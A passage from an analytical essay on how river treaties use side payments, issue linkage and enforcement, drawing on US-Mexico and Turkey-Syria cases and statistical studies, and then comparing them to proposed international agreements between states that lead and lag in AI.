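The treaty's first major test was over salt. It guaranteed Mexico a volume of Colorado River water but set no standard for its quality. Between 1960 and 1962, as American farms diverted more water and drained salty water back into the river, the dissolved salts reaching Mexico rose from 800 to 1,500 parts per million, according to Frisvold and Caswell. Water above about 1,000 parts per million is generally unfit for irrigation, so although the United States was delivering the promised volume, much of it was no use to Mexican farmers.

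The countries settled the dispute in 1973 with Minute 242. The United States agreed to deliver water no more than 115 parts per million saltier than the water at Imperial Dam, on the American side. This prevents the United States from sending Mexico much worse water than its own farmers get. It does not limit the river's salinity, so if the level at Imperial Dam rises by 200 parts per million, Mexico's limit rises by the same amount.

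Sewage created the opposite problem, because Mexico is upstream on the Tijuana River, which runs into California. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration wanted Mexico to pay half the cost of joint treatment projects, though most of the benefits would go to Americans. Frisvold and Caswell show why this could not work. If Mexico gets a fifth of a project's benefits and pays half its costs, it gains only when total benefits exceed 2.5 times the costs. If it gets a tenth, total benefits must exceed five times the costs.

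Mexico refused to pay half of a $730 million project and built its own smaller system. In 1990, under Minute 283, the two governments agreed on a joint sewage plant in San Diego, and Mexico paid only what it would have spent on its own next plant. The United States, the downstream state, paid the rest, as in the simple bargain with a side payment. Because the United States could afford this, the countries did not have to link sewage to another issue.

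### The debt of 2020 to 2025

Mexico has missed its Rio Grande water delivery target several times since 1994. In the five years that ended on 24 October 2025, it delivered 884,861 acre-feet, about half of what it owed, according to the IBWC. It must deliver the remaining 865,139 acre-feet by October 2030. Mexico blamed drought. Texan farmers and politicians also blamed Mexico's water management, and the US Department of Agriculture points out that water shortages forced the last sugar mill in Texas to close in 2024.

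Mexico's government also had trouble getting its own farmers to cooperate. In 2020, farmers in Chihuahua seized the La Boquilla dam to stop the government from sending water north. These farmers get none of the Colorado River water that Mexico receives under the same treaty, so the exchange that made sense to the two governments in 1944 gave the farmers little reason to comply.

In March 2025 the United States pressed Mexico over the Rio Grande by refusing a request to deliver Colorado River water to Tijuana. It cited Mexico's shortfall in Rio Grande deliveries. Since 1972 the United States had sent some of Mexico's Colorado water to the city through California's aqueducts at Mexico's request, and it had never before refused. These deliveries had recently averaged 1,678 acre-feet a year, about 0.1 per cent of Mexico's Colorado allotment, and the refusal did not reduce the allotment itself.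 But it linked two rivers that, according to the Congressional Research Service, the governments had until recently largely dealt with as separate issues.

President Trump then brought trade into the dispute. In April 2025 he raised the possibility of tariffs and sanctions, and later that month Mexico promised to reduce the shortfall (Congressional Research Service, 2025). With the debt still large in December, he threatened an extra 5 per cent tariff on Mexican goods. On 12 December the governments announced that Mexico would release 202,000 acre-feet while they negotiated a longer plan. Their joint statement said that if either failed to comply, the other could act in its national interest, subject to its treaty obligations.

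The United States and Mexico reached a settlement on 3 February 2026. Mexico agreed to deliver at least 350,000 acre-feet every year until 2030 and to produce a detailed plan for repaying its water debt. The treaty itself has no annual minimum, according to Naharnet's *Mexico agrees to make more predictable water deliveries to the US*. USDA says the new commitment applies "regardless of moisture conditions", so Mexico has lost much of the flexibility that the five-year average gave it.

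Mexico met the first annual target on 24 October 2026, during what its foreign ministry called an extreme drought (Sánchez Jiménez, 2026, *Mexico Meets Minimum Annual Water Delivery to the US Despite Extreme Drought*). The US agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, confirmed this but said that Mexico still had to repay the old debt. The IBWC had counted only 3,159 acre-feet towards that debt. Unless the reservoirs fill, Mexico must deliver an average of about 565,000 acre-feet in each of the next four years to clear the debt and meet its new obligations. That is more than three times its average from 2020 to 2025.

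The threats probably worked, at least for a year. Mexico delivered about twice its recent annual average during a drought, and it accepted a stricter schedule than the treaty required. Year-to-year differences in rainfall and reservoir levels may explain some of the increase. But Mexico sold the United States about $500 billion of goods in 2024, so a 5 per cent tariff on that trade would come to about $25 billion a year, far more than the disputed water is worth. American buyers would bear part of that cost, but Mexico still had good reason to deliver the water rather than risk the tariff.

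Cutting off Colorado water would have been a less useful threat, because the saved water could not have reached Texas and Mexico would then have had little reason to deliver anything on the Rio Grande. Tariffs let the United States pressure Mexico without giving up the water exchange, though they also made the water supply part of a much larger dispute. Members of Congress from Texas want to include the water debt in trade negotiations, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Texas' congressional delegation wants Texas-Mexico water treaty to be part of trade*.

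Meanwhile, the two countries' commissioners signed a new agreement on the Colorado in El Paso on 2 September 2026. It gives Mexico less water (Hager, 2026, *U.S. and Mexico sign new deal for sharing Colorado River water*). Mexico will share the cuts that Arizona, California and Nevada face through 2028 (Loomis, 2026, *Mexico to share Colorado River cuts*). Sharing a shortage is reasonable and follows the 1944 drought clause. But the United States now delivers less water on the Colorado when the river is low, while it expects a fixed minimum from Mexico on the Rio Grande regardless of the weather.

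### Syria, the Orontes and the PKK

The Orontes rises in Lebanon, crosses western Syria and reaches the Mediterranean through the Turkish province of Hatay. Turkey is downstream of Syria there but upstream on the much larger Euphrates, so the two countries could have tried an exchange like the one between the United States and Mexico. Turkey proposed discussing the rivers together in 1965 and 1993, but Syria refused both times, according to Conker and Hussein (2019) in *Hydropolitics and issue-linkage along the Orontes River Basin*.

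The main obstacle was Hatay, a province that France let Turkey take in 1939, when France ruled Syria. Syrian governments continued to regard it as stolen. Negotiating with Turkey over the Orontes would have meant accepting that Hatay, where the river reaches the sea, belonged to Turkey. A Syrian official once told a Turkish academic that he would discuss the Orontes if Turkey gave him asylum, because he would not be able to go home afterwards.

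Turkey also had much less to gain on the Orontes, where it was worried about pollution and floods, than Syria had on the Euphrates. The Orontes supplies 13.6 per cent of Syria's water resources but only 0.6 per cent of Turkey's, and nearly half of its flow originates in Turkey. A former head of Turkey's waterworks summed up Syria's position as "mine is mine, but yours is negotiable". The complaint was fair, although Syria would have had to give up a territorial claim as well as some water.

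Syria also pressed Turkey by sheltering the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) and its leader, Abdullah Öcalan. The PKK began an armed campaign in Turkey in 1984, while Turkey was building the Southeastern Anatolia Project, a series of dams on the Euphrates and Tigris. Conker and Hussein describe support for armed groups as one of the means Syria used to undermine the project.

In July 1987 Turkey's prime minister, Turgut Özal, went to Damascus, where Turkey and Syria signed two protocols. Under one, Turkey promised to let an average of more than 500 cubic metres a second of Euphrates water cross the border while it filled the reservoir behind its Atatürk dam, and until Turkey, Syria and Iraq agreed on a final division. That is about 16 cubic kilometres a year, roughly half the river's natural flow there. If the average fell short in one month, Turkey would make up the difference in the next.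 Under the other protocol, each government promised to stop groups on its territory from attacking the other country.

The water promise did not formally depend on the security promise, but the governments signed both during the same visit, and each got what it most wanted from the other. Syria's support for the PKK probably helped it get a figure in writing. But Turkey had already promised foreign lenders minimum releases from earlier dams, so it might have offered Syria something anyway.

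The exchange soon led to threats. Öcalan stayed under Syrian protection, and in October 1989 Özal warned that Turkey could cut the flow if Syria did not restrain the PKK. In January 1990 Turkey held back the Euphrates for about a month to start filling the Atatürk reservoir. Turkey had released extra water beforehand and gave technical reasons for the stoppage, but it showed Syria how easily Turkey could carry out the threat.

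In the autumn of 1998 Turkey massed troops on the border and threatened to attack. Öcalan left Syria on 9 October. On 20 October the two governments signed the Adana agreement, in which Syria called the PKK a terrorist organisation and promised to deny it bases, weapons and money. The agreement did not mention water. Syria avoided a war but gave up its best leverage without getting a permanent share of the Euphrates. It still had only the provisional promise of 1987.

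In 1944, Mexico offered water that the United States could get reliably only by agreement. Syria offered to stop harming Turkey, whose army could force Syria to stop. A state that offers to stop doing harm also has a reason to continue it, since it has nothing left to trade once the harm ends.

### Lebanon's argument and the Friendship Dam

Lebanon used linkage against Syria despite being the weaker country. Syrian troops were still in Lebanon when the two governments signed an agreement on the Orontes in 1994. It gave Lebanon 80 million cubic metres a year if the river carried at least 400 million at a gauge near the border, and 20 per cent of the flow if it carried less. The agreement banned new wells in Lebanon's part of the basin but not in Syria's, and made no provision for Lebanese dams.

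Lebanon's negotiators later argued that these terms could hurt Syria too, because Israel could cite them as a precedent in talks over the Jordan, where Syria wanted the return of the Golan Heights and its share of the water. In 1997 Syria agreed to leave five smaller sources out of Lebanon's quota, which gave Lebanon more water in practice. Syria rejected a further revision in December 2001 but accepted it the next month. Lebanon could then take another 16 million cubic metres from wells and build two dams.

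Conker and Hussein credit both the linkage and Syria's weakening grip on Lebanon. The weakening grip was probably necessary, because Lebanon could have made the same argument about Israel in 1994. Lebanon also risked little by making the argument, because it pointed out a danger to Syria without threatening to cause one.

Syria and Turkey became friendlier after the Adana agreement. Syria wanted allies as American pressure on it grew after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Both countries wanted to keep Iraq from breaking up, and trade between them was increasing. The two countries signed about thirty memoranda, four of them on water. Turkey agreed to let Syria pump water from the Tigris, and Syria agreed to a joint dam on the Orontes where the river forms the border. Turkey had obtained talks on both rivers more than forty years after it first asked for them.

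Turkey and Syria called their border dam the Friendship Dam. A joint commission would operate it. Each country would take irrigation water from the reservoir and announce its planned monthly withdrawals at the start of the year. By building the dam with Turkey, Syria came close to accepting the border, though it did not formally give up its claim to Hatay.

The governments inaugurated the project in February 2011, and protests against President Bashar al-Assad spread across Syria the next month. Turkey sided with his opponents. The two governments suspended their agreements, work on the dam stopped, and Syrian officials again called Hatay stolen land. Neither side had complained about the dam, but the project depended on good political relations and ended when those broke down.

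### Keeping a quarrel off the river

Linking the Rio Grande and the Colorado helped the United States and Mexico reach an agreement in 1944, but the link played little part for decades afterward. The treaty kept a separate account for each river and let Mexico make up its shortfalls later, so a missed delivery on one river did not automatically stop the water on the other. In 1989 Özal warned Syria that its water from the Euphrates depended on its conduct on other matters, much as India made Pakistan's water from the Indus depend on Pakistan's conduct in 2025. Such a condition can fail at any time, because the upstream government decides whether its neighbour has met it.

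Two bills in the US Congress would move the 1944 treaty in that direction by tying certain Mexican requests for Colorado water to deliveries on the Rio Grande. The theory of interconnected games partly supports this, since a state that can lose water on one river has more reason to deliver it on another. But the threat has to affect the people who control the water. If the United States again refuses to supply Tijuana, it will hurt the city's residents but not the farmers who want to keep the Rio Grande's water in Chihuahua.

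## What studies of many river treaties find

The Indus, the Nile and the Columbia are famous because their disputes were unusually dangerous or their bargains unusually successful, so they may be a poor guide to ordinary shared rivers. Political scientists have tried to correct for this by comparing hundreds of treaties, but their samples are often smaller than they look. It is also hard to tell what a treaty has achieved, because states choose which treaties to sign.

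### Who pays

In *Patterns of Engagement*, Shlomi Dinar (2005) collected 257 agreements on rivers shared by exactly two states and analysed about 95 that committed the parties to specific actions. Dinar distinguished rivers that cross a border once from rivers that form the border.

The downstream state made a side payment to the upstream state in 25 of 38 agreements (66 per cent) on rivers that cross a border. The upstream state paid in two, and neither paid in the other eleven. None of the nine agreements on rivers that form a border included a side payment, and in the six that involved joint works, the states split the costs equally. Neither state is upstream on such a river, and a state that pollutes it also pollutes its own bank, so neither has to pay the other to take care of the water.

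Downstream states paid in only 3 of the 10 agreements that divided a river's water, but in 22 of the 28 on other subjects, such as hydropower, floods and pollution. The simple bargain in which D buys seven units of water from U is therefore unusual in practice. Governments may find it easier to pay for a dam or a treatment plant because this doesn't concede that the neighbour owned the river.

Dinar also expected wealth to matter, since a rich upstream state can afford to help its neighbour without being paid. The table sorts the 28 agreements by the two states' income per person, which is classed as unequal if one state's was about twice the other's.

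| Relative wealth | Agreements | Downstream state paid | Nobody paid | Upstream state paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 13 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Downstream state richer | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Upstream state richer | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Downstream states almost always paid when they were about as rich as the upstream state, so payment does not depend on the downstream state being richer. Payment was less common when the upstream state was richer, as Dinar predicted, but five agreements are too few to establish a pattern.

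The other figures also come from fewer independent cases than the totals suggest. All seven pollution agreements were between the United States and Mexico. Three pairs of countries (the United States with Mexico, the United States with Canada, and India with Bhutan) account for 12 of the 22 payments. Six of the 22 were compensation to the upstream state for damage from downstream works, such as a reservoir that backed up across the border, rather than payment for a service. Dinar's focus on two-state rivers leaves out the Indus, the Nile and the Mekong.

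### Upstream power

Tir and Stinnett (2012), in *Weathering climate change*, studied pairs of countries that had signed any of 315 river agreements between 1950 and 2002. For each pair and year, they recorded whether a militarized dispute began, in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against the other. A pair was 91 per cent more likely to start such a dispute if its river put one state upstream of the other, after allowing for distance, trade, alliances and several other influences. These disputes could be about any issue, not just water. Tir and Stinnett reason that a quarrel over a river can worsen relations generally, but their data cannot show that it did.

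*Implications of hydro-political dependency for international water cooperation and conflict* finds, by contrast, that upstream-downstream dependence has either a very small effect on water cooperation or one too weak to distinguish from chance. The paper repeats three prominent studies with better data. Earlier studies used very simple descriptions of river geography, while this one combines terrain, water flow and borders to measure more precisely how far states depend on their upstream neighbours.

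Both results could be right, because a military dispute differs from a failure to cooperate over water. Dependence also gives a downstream state more reason both to complain and to make a deal, and the two effects may cancel out.

Marit Brochmann and Paul Hensel found in *The Effectiveness of Negotiations over International River Claims* (2011) that talks over disputed rivers were less likely to succeed when water was acutely scarce, or when the upstream state on a cross-border river was the stronger one. Talks were more likely to succeed when the states had closer relations, or when the river had many uses, which gave negotiators more to trade. Earlier research had found that scarcity also makes states more likely to start negotiating, so talks over the driest rivers may be common but rarely lead to agreement.

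This partly supports the political scientist Miriam Lowi, who argued in 1993 that cooperation is likely when a basin's dominant state is downstream and needs the water, but not when it is upstream. Dinar objects that the United States agreed in 1973 to pay for desalinating Colorado River water, even though it was upstream of Mexico and far stronger. That disproves a strict version of Lowi's theory, but it doesn't rule out a tendency for strong upstream states to hold out. Neither do the payments in Dinar's treaties, because a set of treaties leaves out talks that failed.

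Many rivers shared by three or more states have treaties between only two of them, a pattern that Neda Zawahri and Sara Mitchell studied in 2011. Part of the reason is probably that negotiating is harder with more states, since five states have ten relationships to settle and two have only one. A strong upstream state may also get better terms from its neighbours one at a time than from all of them together. A strong downstream state can gain from leaving others out too, as Egypt did when it divided the Nile with Sudan in 1959. In a database of country pairs, that agreement counts as cooperation between Egypt and Sudan, although it also contributed to their later dispute with Ethiopia.

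Boyes and Lynch-Dombroski (2025), in *River Conflicts and Hydrological Dominance*, use a global dataset of rivers and agreements from 1946 to 2018 to study how the direction of flow and the balance of power affect conflict and cooperation. They argue that relative hydrological dominance, roughly one state's advantage over another in controlling the water, can determine whether states want to cooperate or are willing to risk a military dispute. If they are right, dominance affects both which treaties exist and how peaceful their members are, so a researcher who ignores it could wrongly credit a treaty with keeping the peace.

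### Linkage

Minh Duong's Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Link Up and Drink* (2025), tests whether issue linkage makes states' promises about water more credible. Duong found that linkage did not always make water cooperation more successful, but it did when the water issue was part of a larger negotiation on other subjects. This suggests that linking water to trade or security may work better than linking one water issue to another. However, one student thesis is limited evidence, and the Friendship Dam on the Orontes shows that a project tied to a wider political relationship can end when that relationship does.

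*Energy resources and the risk of conflict in shared river basins* offers firmer support for exchanging energy for water. It compares pairs of states that share a river according to which state has energy resources. Cooperation was best where the downstream state had energy to trade for water, and conflict was most likely where both states had energy. Having the right goods to trade does not guarantee a lasting deal, however. Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan had fuel to offer Kyrgyzstan, but the three states' 1998 agreement on the Syr Darya failed within a few years.

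Linkage is also difficult to count because governments often leave it out of the treaty text. Someone who read only the 1987 water protocol between Turkey and Syria, for instance, would miss its link to security. Dinar prefers to explain the 1973 Colorado agreement by American wealth, partly because the text mentions no other issue, but that omission does not rule out linkage. Databases built from treaty texts probably undercount both linkage and side payments for this reason.

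### Monitoring, enforcement and commissions

Tir and Stinnett mainly wanted to find out whether better-designed treaties prevent conflict. They gave each treaty one point for each of four features it included: monitoring, enforcement, a procedure for resolving disputes, and an international organisation with some authority. About 47 per cent of treaties provided for monitoring, 35 per cent for dispute resolution and 35 per cent for an organisation, but only 7 per cent for enforcement. The average score was 1.25.

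Tir and Stinnett report that a treaty with all four features made a militarized dispute 71 per cent less likely than a treaty with none. That figure appears too high. In their statistical model, each feature has a coefficient of −0.173, so four features multiply the odds of a dispute (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) by e^(−0.692), or 0.50. Halving the odds cannot reduce the probability by more than half. Tir and Stinnett's separate calculation for pairs with a typical amount of water agrees with the coefficient.

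| Features in the treaty | Headline fall in probability | Fall in odds implied by the coefficient | Fall in probability, typical water supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| 3 | 58% | 40% | 41% |
| 4 | 71% | 50% | 50% |

A reduction of up to half would still be valuable, but the estimate is imprecise. The coefficient has a standard error of 0.066, so the 95 per cent range for all four features combined is a 16 to 70 per cent fall in the odds.

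Tir and Stinnett also conclude that these features help most where water is scarcest. They calculate that a full set of them cuts the probability of a dispute by 56 per cent under severe scarcity and by 37 per cent when water is abundant. The evidence for this difference is weak, because the term in the model that measures it is smaller than its standard error.

The scoring is also crude, because a treaty gets the same point for dispute resolution whether it sends disputes to regular meetings of officials or to binding arbitration. The Indus treaty's compulsory arbitration could therefore score no higher on this measure than the Ganges treaty's "mutual discussion".

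Mitchell and Zawahri considered the features separately in *The Effectiveness of Treaty Design in Addressing Water Disputes*. They used the Issue Correlates of War (ICOW) project's records of diplomatic disagreements over cross-border rivers, so their disputes, unlike Tir and Stinnett's, were definitely about water. Information exchange and enforcement were the most effective provisions at keeping disagreements from becoming militarized and at helping negotiations settle them.

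The result for information exchange is plausible because downstream states on the Mekong and the Chenab could not tell why the river had dropped. The result for enforcement should be read more cautiously because so few treaties provide for it. Military disputes over rivers are also rare. Version 1.1 of the ICOW river data covers 36 rivers and 82 disagreements between pairs of states, which led to 190 attempts at peaceful settlement but only 19 militarized disputes. When researchers divide 19 disputes among several kinds of treaty, one or two cases can change the result.

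*Climate change, conflict, and cooperation* (2015), which measures cooperation instead of military disputes, also finds that pairs of countries cooperate more when their treaties have more institutional mechanisms, and that some mechanisms matter more than others. Karreth and Tir (2018), in *International agreement design and the moderating role of domestic bureaucratic quality*, add that the effect of a treaty's design depends on the governments that carry it out. For instance, a river commission can share only the measurements its members' agencies manage to collect.

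### The selection problem

All these comparisons are complicated by states choosing whether to sign a treaty. Suppose there are 100 pairs of states, 50 with an easy river and 50 with a hard one. Over ten years, an easy pair has a 5 per cent chance of a military dispute and a hard pair a 25 per cent chance, and treaties make no difference. If 40 easy pairs and 10 hard pairs sign treaties, on average 9 per cent of the pairs with treaties will have a dispute, against 21 per cent of those without, so treaties will seem to have more than halved the risk.

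The bias can also make treaties seem to cause conflict. If states with easy rivers see no need for a treaty, and 40 hard pairs but only 10 easy ones sign, the figures are reversed.

Tir and Stinnett think the second bias is more likely in their data. They cite earlier findings that scarcity leads states to sign treaties and to include more institutions, and that a history of conflict between two states predicts neither. They also modelled the formation of treaties and the start of disputes together, and the effect of treaty design remained. This evidence makes their result more credible, but every pair of states in their sample had signed a treaty, so the study compares strong treaties with weak ones and cannot show what happens on rivers with no treaty. States may also accept strong terms only when they already expect to comply. Thailand, for example, refused binding arbitration on the Mekong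 in the 1990s, when it wanted the freedom to divert water.

In *Do treaties matter?*, Dinar, Katz and colleagues (2019) used records of cooperative and hostile events from 1948 to 2008 to compare basins with and without treaties, and also the same basins before and after signing. They found only limited support for the claim that treaties make a difference. *Climate change and water variability*, a working paper by the same four researchers, had used the same event records and concluded that treaties promote cooperation. The difference suggests that the finding depends on how researchers make the comparison.

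Comparing a basin with its own past removes the effect of fixed differences in terrain and climate between basins, but not the effect of when a treaty is signed. India and Bangladesh reached their 1977 and 1996 agreements soon after changes of government that improved relations, and they might have cooperated more in those years even without a treaty.

States also choose which disagreements to pursue. In a master's thesis, *State Willingness to Initiate and Manage Interstate River Claims*, Samuel Driggers argues that governments are more willing to start a river dispute when much of a leader's political support is at stake in the basin. A river that harms people with little political influence may therefore never appear in a database of disputes, and researchers who use the database would mistake it for a peaceful one.

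### Third parties

*Third party conflict management of transboundary river disputes* (2015) was the first large comparison of mediators' role in reaching river agreements, covering Asia and Africa from 1948 to 2007. Before it, most of what researchers knew about mediators on rivers came from individual cases. Selection makes such comparisons difficult too, because mediators will seem less useful than they are if they step in only after direct talks have failed, and more useful if they choose disputes that are close to settlement.

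Mitchell and Zawahri found that enforcement provisions in treaties led to more attempts by third parties to settle disputes and made states more likely to comply with the agreements they reached. Third parties may therefore be more effective when a treaty already contains something for them to enforce.

Zawahri is less optimistic about mediation's long-term results. In *Third party mediation of international river disputes*, her 2009 study of the Indus, she argues that mediators can use rewards and pressure to help states sign a treaty, but that the resulting cooperation is usually unstable. She still considers mediation worthwhile, given what might happen without it. India and Pakistan's record since then fits her view, although one river cannot show how mediation usually turns out.

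## River treaties as precedents for agreements between states that lead and lag in AI

Papers on international AI agreements usually take their precedents from arms control. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws on nuclear and other security agreements, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) adds climate and ozone treaties. River treaties seem to be missing from this literature, so the comparison here is an inference from the river cases. Arms control mostly deals with rivals that threaten each other with the same weapons. In a river treaty, one state often controls something its neighbour needs, and some of the bargains now proposed for AI look more like that.

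### What "upstream" would mean

To use an advanced AI system, a country needs either a copy of the model and the chips to run it, or access to a model that someone else is running. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that developers produce through training on thousands of chips. A state can be upstream of others by controlling the chips, the weights or the access.

Several states are upstream in the AI chip supply chain. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) notes that the United States had to coordinate its chip restrictions on China with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Any of them could weaken the restrictions by selling more to China, much as a country midway along a river can take water that others have agreed to pass downstream.

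A developer can publish a model's weights for anyone to copy, or keep them and sell access over the internet. Access sold this way is easy to cut off. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, an American developer, withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). An executive order the same month had asked only for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The withdrawal, like East Punjab's closing of the canals in 1948, showed customers how quickly an upstream government could act, whatever the written rules.

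In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover Chinese companies that deploy restricted models abroad, but would exempt technology that is already public and foreigners who use a model through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). China has long been downstream of the United States and its allies in advanced chips, but companies in many countries build on models that Chinese developers have published. Two states that each control something the other wants could negotiate over both together, as the United States and Mexico did with their two rivers. However, China can no longer withhold the models its developers have published.

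### What leaders and laggards would trade

Dennis and colleagues study how countries that lead in AI could share its benefits, partly in return for restraint by others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that all countries stop short of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The institute, an American organisation, considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to restrain one another by threatening sabotage.

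| | Leader gives | Laggard gives | Who verifies | Why the leader would stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit sharing | Computing power, access to models or money | Compliance with safety rules, less racing, diplomatic support | Auditors and cloud companies, perhaps devices in the chips | Markets, allies and a safer competition |
| Ban on superintelligence | Its lead and its largest training runs | Its own large training runs | A joint technical body, American and Chinese inspectors, intelligence services | Fear of superintelligence, and the loss of its chips if it leaves |
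| Deterrence | Any bid for a monopoly on advanced AI | Any bid of its own | Intelligence services, perhaps inspectors | Fear of sabotage |

When a river treaty involves payment, the downstream state usually pays. Under benefit sharing, the leading AI state would pay, as upstream China did when it offered its Mekong neighbours loans while keeping full control of its dams. Dennis and colleagues compare benefit sharing to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit the spread of weapons.

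The laggard takes most of the risk in this exchange. If it cuts its research in return for access to foreign models, its outside option gets worse every year, because its engineers move on and its own models fall further behind. The leader can then ask for more. Dennis and colleagues warn that leaders could break their promises or threaten to withdraw access to force policies on a dependent country. A leader could also impose new export controls so that it can offer to lift them in the talks. Similarly, an upstream state that builds a dam can demand more in return for restraint.

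The laggard would be safer if it received chips or model weights that it could keep. But in some models of AI competition, sharing technology can narrow the gap enough to draw a laggard into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Money is less likely to do this, though a promise of money may not be very credible. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations' target for foreign aid in 2023.

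### A ban run by two states

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, which is less than some developers were already using in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead and some of the benefits of AI, but they think a race would be worse.

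Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, and each would have a veto. The vetoes are realistic, since neither country would sign an agreement that the other controlled, but they weaken enforcement. The council can order a surprise inspection of a suspected site only by consensus, so either power could block an inspection in its own territory, as Laos blocked a longer review of its Xayaburi dam. The draft partly makes up for this by protecting whistleblowers and letting each power collect its own intelligence, including from satellites.

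Every other country would have to follow rules that two states could amend without its consent. Countries that stayed out would be denied AI chips. Egypt and Sudan also divided the Nile without including the countries upstream, and Ethiopia eventually built its dam anyway. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to win over or pressure nearly everyone, with force as a last resort. That may work while a few companies make all the advanced chips, but it would become harder if more countries learned to make them.

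### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would keep a treaty without a threat of force behind it. In their view, a state that seemed close to a monopoly on superintelligence would alarm its rivals whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so the rivals would disable the project first. No state would try to gain a monopoly because each would expect this response. The threat could also persuade states to accept inspections, since a government that can show its data centres are harmless is less likely to have them attacked.

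Threatening to sabotage another state's AI project is closer to Egypt's position on the Nile than to any river treaty. Egypt hinted at force for decades, but the hints lost much of their value once Ethiopia had filled the reservoir of the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam. Similarly, damaging a data centre achieves much less after its owner has finished training a model and stored copies elsewhere. A rival therefore has to act early, when it knows least about what the project will produce.

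*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race but raises serious objections. Sabotage could escalate into war, and it would probably slow AI rather than stop it permanently. If developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Deterrence also gives the lagging state only protection from a monopoly.

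### Leaving the agreement

India's suspension of the Indus treaty showed that an upstream state can walk away with little loss to itself once its neighbour has delivered its side of the bargain. Scher and colleagues try to deter such exits from their proposed AI agreement by requiring a state that leaves to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. But a government that has decided its vital interests require it to leave is unlikely to want to hand over its chips first. They also mention stronger options, such as switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, or putting important data centres in third countries. These would work more like the Columbia treaty, in which each side can still withhold something the other values.

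Finke studies how an agreement to cap training might end. He assumes that China and the members of NATO sign it, that the United States is about seven months ahead of China, and that neither side can switch off the other's chips. Under these assumptions, a state would comply mainly to protect its reputation. The Indus is a mixed precedent for relying on reputation. In 1948 Nehru worried that closing the canals would damage India's standing in the world, but in 2025 India accepted that damage.

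Finke recommends a notice period of four months, roughly the shortest time in which developers have built a large data centre. A longer period could leave members behind an outsider that suddenly acquired enough chips to compete, while a shorter one would give them little time to respond to another member's withdrawal. Either country must give ten years' notice to end the Columbia treaty, but dams take years to build, whereas a seven-month lead in AI could disappear before a 12-month notice period ended.

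Finke also expects that a state might try to leave by citing a fundamental change of circumstances, most likely because a country outside the agreement was about to overtake its members. The Indus ruling of August 2026 suggests this would be difficult. The arbitrators rejected India's argument partly because the parties could have foreseen changes such as population growth. Anyone negotiating an AI agreement today can likewise foresee that outsiders may catch up. A leader would therefore want an explicit exit clause, as Finke recommends.

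None of the eight treaties and treaty groups that Finke reviewed has a provision for ending once it has achieved its purpose. For an AI agreement, he proposes a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If that period can end before the members have agreed on conditions, the state that would gain most from having no limits can wait for them to lapse, as India can on the Ganges. Keeping the old limits in force until the members agree would remove that advantage, but it would make the leader more reluctant to sign.

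### A lead can be lost

The United States could lose its lead over China in AI, whereas India will always be upstream of Pakistan. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused AI development, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A state that might soon be behind has some reason to accept rules that protect whoever is behind, just as the United States and Mexico each had an interest in rules for the river on which it was downstream.

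This argument is weaker if leading states expect their advantage to grow. AI already helps develop better AI, so a government may believe that a lead of a few months will soon become permanent. It would then see a pause as giving up far more than a few months' lead.

An equal cap could also erase a state's lead in AI, whereas a water treaty leaves the upstream state upstream. India kept its position on the western rivers after it promised to let them flow, and could use it again 65 years later. A leader that stops at 10²⁴ operations while others catch up to the same limit may never recover its lead. The lagging state would then have less to fear from a broken agreement than Pakistan does, which is a good reason for it to sign and for the leader to hesitate.

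### Water runs out and models can be copied

An upstream state can no longer use water it has sent to its neighbour, whereas a developer can give a model to another country and still have it. Side payments in AI should therefore require giving up much less than side payments on a river, although the chips that run the model are scarce and a chip in use for one country is unavailable to another.

A leader also cannot take back model weights that it has handed over, because the laggard can copy them. If the leader instead provides access to a model over the internet, it can cut that access off if the laggard breaks its promises. Dennis and colleagues therefore suggest starting with controlled access. The laggard has the opposite interest, because a model on its own chips is much harder to take away. Kyrgyzstan ran a risk similar to the leader's when it released water before its neighbours had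 sent their fuel. To reduce these risks, the two sides could exchange small amounts of access and restraint at short intervals, so that neither ever had to trust the other with much.

### Harm that reaches the leader

An upstream state that takes too much water usually harms only its neighbours. An uncontrolled AI system could also harm its makers, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that lost control of its AI would endanger all the others too. A state that leads in AI may therefore want restraint out of self-interest.

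Suppose a race is worth 100 to the leader and 40 to the laggard, but might end in a disaster in which each would lose 1,000. If both hold back, each gets 20. The table shows each state's expected gain from racing, after subtracting the expected loss from disaster.

| Chance of disaster in a race | Leader, racing | Laggard, racing | Possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80 | 20 | None, because the leader wants at least 60 and the laggard gains nothing |
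| 6% | 40 | −20 | The laggard pays the leader 20 to 40 |
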